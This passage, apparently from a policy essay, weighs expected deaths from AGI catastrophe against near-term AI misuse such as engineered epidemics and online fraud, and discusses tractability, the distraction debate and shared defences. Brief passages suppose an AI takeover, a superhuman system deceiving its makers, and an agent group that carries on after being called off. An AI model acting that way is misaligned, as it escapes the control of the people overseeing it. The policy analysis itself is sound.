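The timeline matters again if the chance of catastrophe after AGI arrives is very low, such as one in 10,000 instead of one in ten. The expected toll from AGI is then 80,000 deaths multiplied by the chance of arrival, compared with about 41,000 from misuse at the lower rate. AGI then ranks first only if its chance of arriving within ten years is at least slightly better than even. The timeline therefore matters most to people who think AGI will probably be safe, since those who consider it very dangerous should rank it first on almost any timeline.

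### Why tractability can matter more than size

These calculations compare whole risks, but the value of a government programme depends on how much of a risk it can remove. Suppose two disasters would cause equal losses, and one has a 10% chance of happening while the other has a 3% chance. A programme that removes a hundredth of the larger risk lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A programme with the same cost that removes two-thirds of the smaller risk lowers the chance by 2 points, which makes it 20 times as valuable.

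The experts predicted that safeguards would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If an epidemic killed 1.4 million people, that would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year. As a rough comparison, an AGI programme would have to lower the yearly chance of losing 800 million people by about 0.0015 percentage points to prevent as many.

Nobody could tell whether an AGI safety research programme had reduced the danger. Some of this research might even increase the danger by making companies confident enough to build systems they would otherwise have left alone. By contrast, an inspector can check DNA screening by sending suppliers test orders and counting how many they catch. Governments can therefore correct a failing screening programme, which is a strong practical reason to fund screening even for people who consider AGI the greater danger. It is a weaker reason to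 stop funding AGI safety research, because that research could produce better ways of measuring progress.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harm?

Critics often say that warnings about AGI take attention away from people whom AI is already harming. According to an essay in Undark, those who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on existential risk partly because companies give up much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with immediate harms.

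In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make the public less concerned about present problems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of universities in Zurich. Some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. All then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

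Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. In an announcement from the University of Zurich, Fabrizio Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the idea that more concern about one danger must mean less about another. But the critics are usually talking about scarcer resources, such as a parliament's time for debate or a regulator's staff. People can tell a survey that they care about both problems, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them. A few headlines in an experiment may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

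A better test of whether interest in AGI distracts governments from misuse would compare budgets, new laws and enforcement before and after a surge in that interest. Without such a test, the only evidence is individual examples. Britain outlawed models made for generating child abuse images, and the United States adopted its DNA screening policy, during years when warnings about AGI were common. These examples show that governments can act on misuse despite such warnings, though they might have done more without them.

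### Measures that help with both

Some researchers reject the choice between near-term and long-term work. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that researchers focused on near-term issues and those focused on long-term ones share many problems. Both need ways to understand why a system behaves as it does, to keep it reliable in unfamiliar situations and to hold its makers responsible. An audit team that learns to inspect today's fraud-detection software may be better at inspecting a far more capable system later.

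General skills and institutions can help with both near-term misuse and AGI, but some work helps with only one, such as a hotline for victims of voice fraud or research on how a superhuman system might deceive its makers.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the two groups could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons. For example, a campaigner against fraud and a researcher worried about AGI might both want companies to report serious incidents. Their agreement could easily break down over details, such as whether companies should report every scam or the regulator should spend its time on the few most capable models.

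Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether existential risk has to arrive as a single event, and distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society. Years of fraud and propaganda might leave people unable to trust what they see or hear, while attacks on infrastructure and growing surveillance weaken institutions. Society might then collapse after a shock it would once have survived. On this view, reducing misuse is part of preventing existential catastrophe.

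The accumulative picture is plausible but hard to test. Societies also adapt, as banks do when they add checks after a wave of fraud, so harms don't simply add up. If Kasirzadeh is right, the simple comparison underestimates misuse because it leaves out how earlier events weaken people's ability to cope with later ones.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, is more concerned with how long dangerous abilities take to spread. The first system with a new ability is usually expensive and under one company's control. Others later reproduce the ability more cheaply, until almost anyone can have it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to prepare, since they probably can't stop the spread for good. For example, when a leading model can first find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use it to repair their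 own programs before criminals have anything as good.

The buffer may be too short for some defences. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. If a Chinese company released such a model with open weights, the buffer would last only about seven months, but the American DNA screening policy will take about eleven months to come fully into force. Governments therefore need to prepare some defences before a dangerous ability first appears, which again requires forecasting.

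### How combined systems change the comparison

If combining AI systems produced general intelligence sooner than improving single models would, it would raise the chance of AGI within ten years. In the simple comparison, a rise from 20% to 30% increases the AGI risk by half. If AGI and misuse caused equal losses, that increase would be enough to rank AGI above misuse at the lower misuse rate.

The evidence for such a large effect is weak. Teams of agents have mostly got their breadth from the general-purpose models inside them, and the measured savings from specialised tools in AI development are small. Forecasters who look at recent progress already count some of the benefit, because the systems they observe use tools and work in teams. Adding a separate allowance for a patchwork AGI could count the same improvement twice.

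Combined systems have a clearer effect on misuse. Agents can already take many of the first steps in using biological tools, and Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that language models might eventually become better designers than the specialised tools. In both cases, biological harm comes to depend more on progress in general-purpose AI. The calculation can allow for this by letting *h* change over time. If *h* is 0.3% a year for five years and 1.5% a year for the next five, the chance of at least one epidemic over the decade is 1 − (0.997⁵ × 0.985⁵), or almost 9%, compared with 3% if *h* stays at 0.3%.

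The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a similar link for online crime. They predict that losses reported to the FBI will reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for work on both misuse and AGI.

This link also makes some defences more valuable than the comparison suggests. A defence that blocks a harmful action can work regardless of who or what intended it. For example, a DNA supplier that checks its customers can stop an order from a terrorist or from an AI agent that nobody controls. Tight software permissions can also protect against both.

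However, attacks will become harder to classify as either misuse or loss of control. If a criminal's agent hires other agents, and the group carries on after the criminal tries to call it off, the attack could count as both. A forecaster who estimates the two risks separately and adds them could easily count it twice.
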